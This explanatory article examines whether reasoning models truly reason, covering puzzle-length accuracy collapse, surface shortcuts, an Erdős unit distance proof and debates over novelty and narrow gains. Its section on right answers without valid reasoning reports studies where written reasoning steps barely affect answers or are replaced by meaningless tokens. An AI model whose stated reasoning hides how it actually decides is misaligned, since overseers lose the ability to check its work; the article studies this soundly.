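Tests that keep a familiar puzzle but change its length or appearance have been more controversial. "The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed as puzzles grew. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. A model that knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish without a mistake only 36% of the time. Accuracy can therefore collapse on long puzzles even when a model knows the method, though such a model is still unreliable for carrying out long algorithms.

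Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong because they reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He also said it would be interesting to repeat the tests, so his claim still needs to be supported by published scores.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could solve visual analogy puzzles through surface-level shortcuts. An accuracy score alone doesn't show whether a model used such a shortcut or the intended rule. In ARC Prize's replays, Opus 4.7 similarly completed the first level of ka59 despite misunderstanding what a click did. The harder second level exposed the mistake. A good altered puzzle exposes a shortcut in the same way, by changing the features that the shortcut depends on.

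### Right answers without valid reasoning

Several studies that Quanta describes suggest that a model's written reasoning is less useful than it appears for telling whether the model was right for the wrong reasons. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps of open models had minimal influence on their answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half of the steps hardly lowered the scores. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that a model could use a meaningless string of dots in place of readable reasoning.

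Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his group trained a model on wrong or irrelevant chains of thought instead of correct ones, and it did no worse on a formal reasoning task. When they trained a model only on correct chains of thought, it still sometimes wrote invalid reasoning before a correct solution. This can also happen in RLVR, which checks only the result.

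Kambhampati hypothesises that reasoning models do something between matching patterns and reasoning, which he calls approximate retrieval. On this account, the intermediate text makes a good answer more probable, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, and its literal meaning may not matter. Something similar happened in the experiments with opening tokens, where the word "Okay" greatly improved a base model's solutions although it contains no mathematics.

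But the content of the reasoning text sometimes matters. In Gandhi's Countdown experiment, training on placeholder tokens gave Llama little or no benefit, while training on solutions that showed checking and backtracking helped, even when their answers were wrong. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest the same for a much stronger model. When the harness discarded Astra's reasoning between moves, the score fell by more than 30 points, so the reasoning must have contained something the model needed. It may still not have been a faithful account of how the model chose its moves. Kambhampati's findings also come from small models on narrow tasks, and the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that such findings may not apply to the newest commercial systems.

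### The unit distance problem

Mathematics is a harder test of novelty than games or puzzles. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, but the people who wrote the problems know the answers. An open problem has no known solution for a model to memorise, so solving one rules out the simplest kind of recall, even if the training data are secret.

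In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points lie in a plane. Three points can form a triangle with three such pairs. Four points allow at most five, which can be achieved with two equilateral triangles that share a side. It is difficult to determine how fast the maximum grows as the number of points becomes very large.

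According to Quanta, the model solved it in one shot. Some other AI systems for mathematics, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, rely on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Bubeck told Quanta that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, without Lean. He also said the company had released the chain of thought, but it had released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model.

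A summary of a model's reasoning can show which ideas a proof uses and how they fit together, and mathematicians can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. But a summary can leave out false starts and make the search look more orderly than it was. It can't show whether the model tried many known techniques until one worked, or identified early on why a particular combination would succeed. Knowing which happened would help to determine whether the model has learned when to use known methods or has found a new one.

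There are other such results besides the unit distance problem. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks that stay connected when any single link is removed. The conjecture is that every such network has a set of loops that together pass along each link exactly twice. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao earlier used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. Rediscoveries are weaker evidence of novelty, since the earlier solution may have been in the training data.

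### Recombination and discovery

Byrnes doesn't think such results take models far beyond human knowledge, since mathematicians can follow them with concepts they already know or can learn from textbooks. He compares this to learning a stranger's name, which is new information but doesn't require a new way of thinking. His main example is the unit distance problem. He notes that the developers didn't release the reasoning for some other results, so mathematicians are still puzzled about how the models found them.

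His standard for real novelty is much higher. Over about two centuries, mathematicians went from the beginnings of modern number theory to the Langlands program, a vast web of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics. Newcomers need years to understand it. He thinks AlphaZero met that standard within its games but RLVR hasn't.

One critic replied that human discoveries are often small in the same sense, because they mostly rearrange familiar concepts. Byrnes answered that this describes only sufficiently small increments of novelty. Kambhampati has a less flattering view of recombination. He thinks models stitch together plausible results from the many examples they have absorbed, and that a check then identifies the correct ones. But this account must also allow for new combinations, because retrieval alone could not have found a complete solution to a problem that nobody had solved.

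A proof that experts can follow may still have been hard to find, because checking a solution is usually much easier than discovering it. Erdős's problem had been open for 80 years, and many people who worked on it presumably knew the concepts needed to follow the proof. In the terms of the composition experiments, they had the separate skills but hadn't found the combination. By that standard, the result is evidence that a current model can solve a problem that differs from its training data in the most important way, by requiring a new combination of skills.

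Byrnes's argument about scale is stronger. A single proof, however surprising, doesn't show that a model can develop a body of theory in which each new concept depends on earlier ones that it also invented. Byrnes believes that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't and never will. He presents this as an opinion without defending it, and admits that he finds it hard to turn into concrete predictions. A clear counterexample would be a new field that a model developed largely by itself and that mathematicians had to study for years, as they now study the Langlands program.

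This dispute about novelty is also separate from the one about imitation and reinforcement. Even if everyone agreed that the proof contained a new method, they wouldn't know whether the model was able to produce it because of the mathematics in its training text or because of practice with rewards. To find out, researchers would need to run the base model on the problem many times and have someone able to judge the partial solutions.

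### Whether the gains have stayed narrow

In his October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord used earlier game-playing programs to explain why he expects narrower gains from reinforcement than from pretraining. DeepMind had hoped that learning one Atari game would help a program with the next, but it usually interfered. One of the company's programs was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. By contrast, each early GPT model had abilities that its developers discovered only after the public tried it. Ord hypothesised that reinforcement would produce fewer such surprises.

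In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could settle a longstanding conjecture, yet the model scored 7.8% on puzzle games that untrained people can finish. This contrast puzzled OpenAI's researchers. The harness was partly responsible, but even with its memory restored, Sol scored below the 48% the researchers estimated for the average tester.

Office work shows a similar contrast. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes results for GDP.xlsx, a test in which models have to follow evidence through a professional spreadsheet and give an answer that someone could rely on. Astra scored 22.9%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 38.3%. Spreadsheets are common and commercially important, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the low scores. However, two tests with different scoring rules can't show that a model is narrow. A score of 22.9% on one could represent more progress than 99.9% on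 the other, depending on how earlier models scored.

Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is the most obvious evidence against Ord. Within six months, the best score under standard conditions rose from almost nothing to 62.7% on games designed to be unlike anything in the training data. If the improvement came from training on mathematics, programming and other work, it's the kind of unplanned gain that he expected to become rarer. If OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, it's another deep gain in a targeted area. Better pretraining could also have contributed, and any gain from that wouldn't count against Ord's claim about reinforcement.

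Smaller experiments have had mixed results. In the study that MBZUAI described, models trained by reinforcement on mathematics also improved at programming and science, but not at logic puzzles. A fair test of the strongest models would compare each new model's progress in mathematics with its progress in a field that no company had used for reinforcement. Outsiders can't choose such a field with confidence until developers disclose which tasks they train on.
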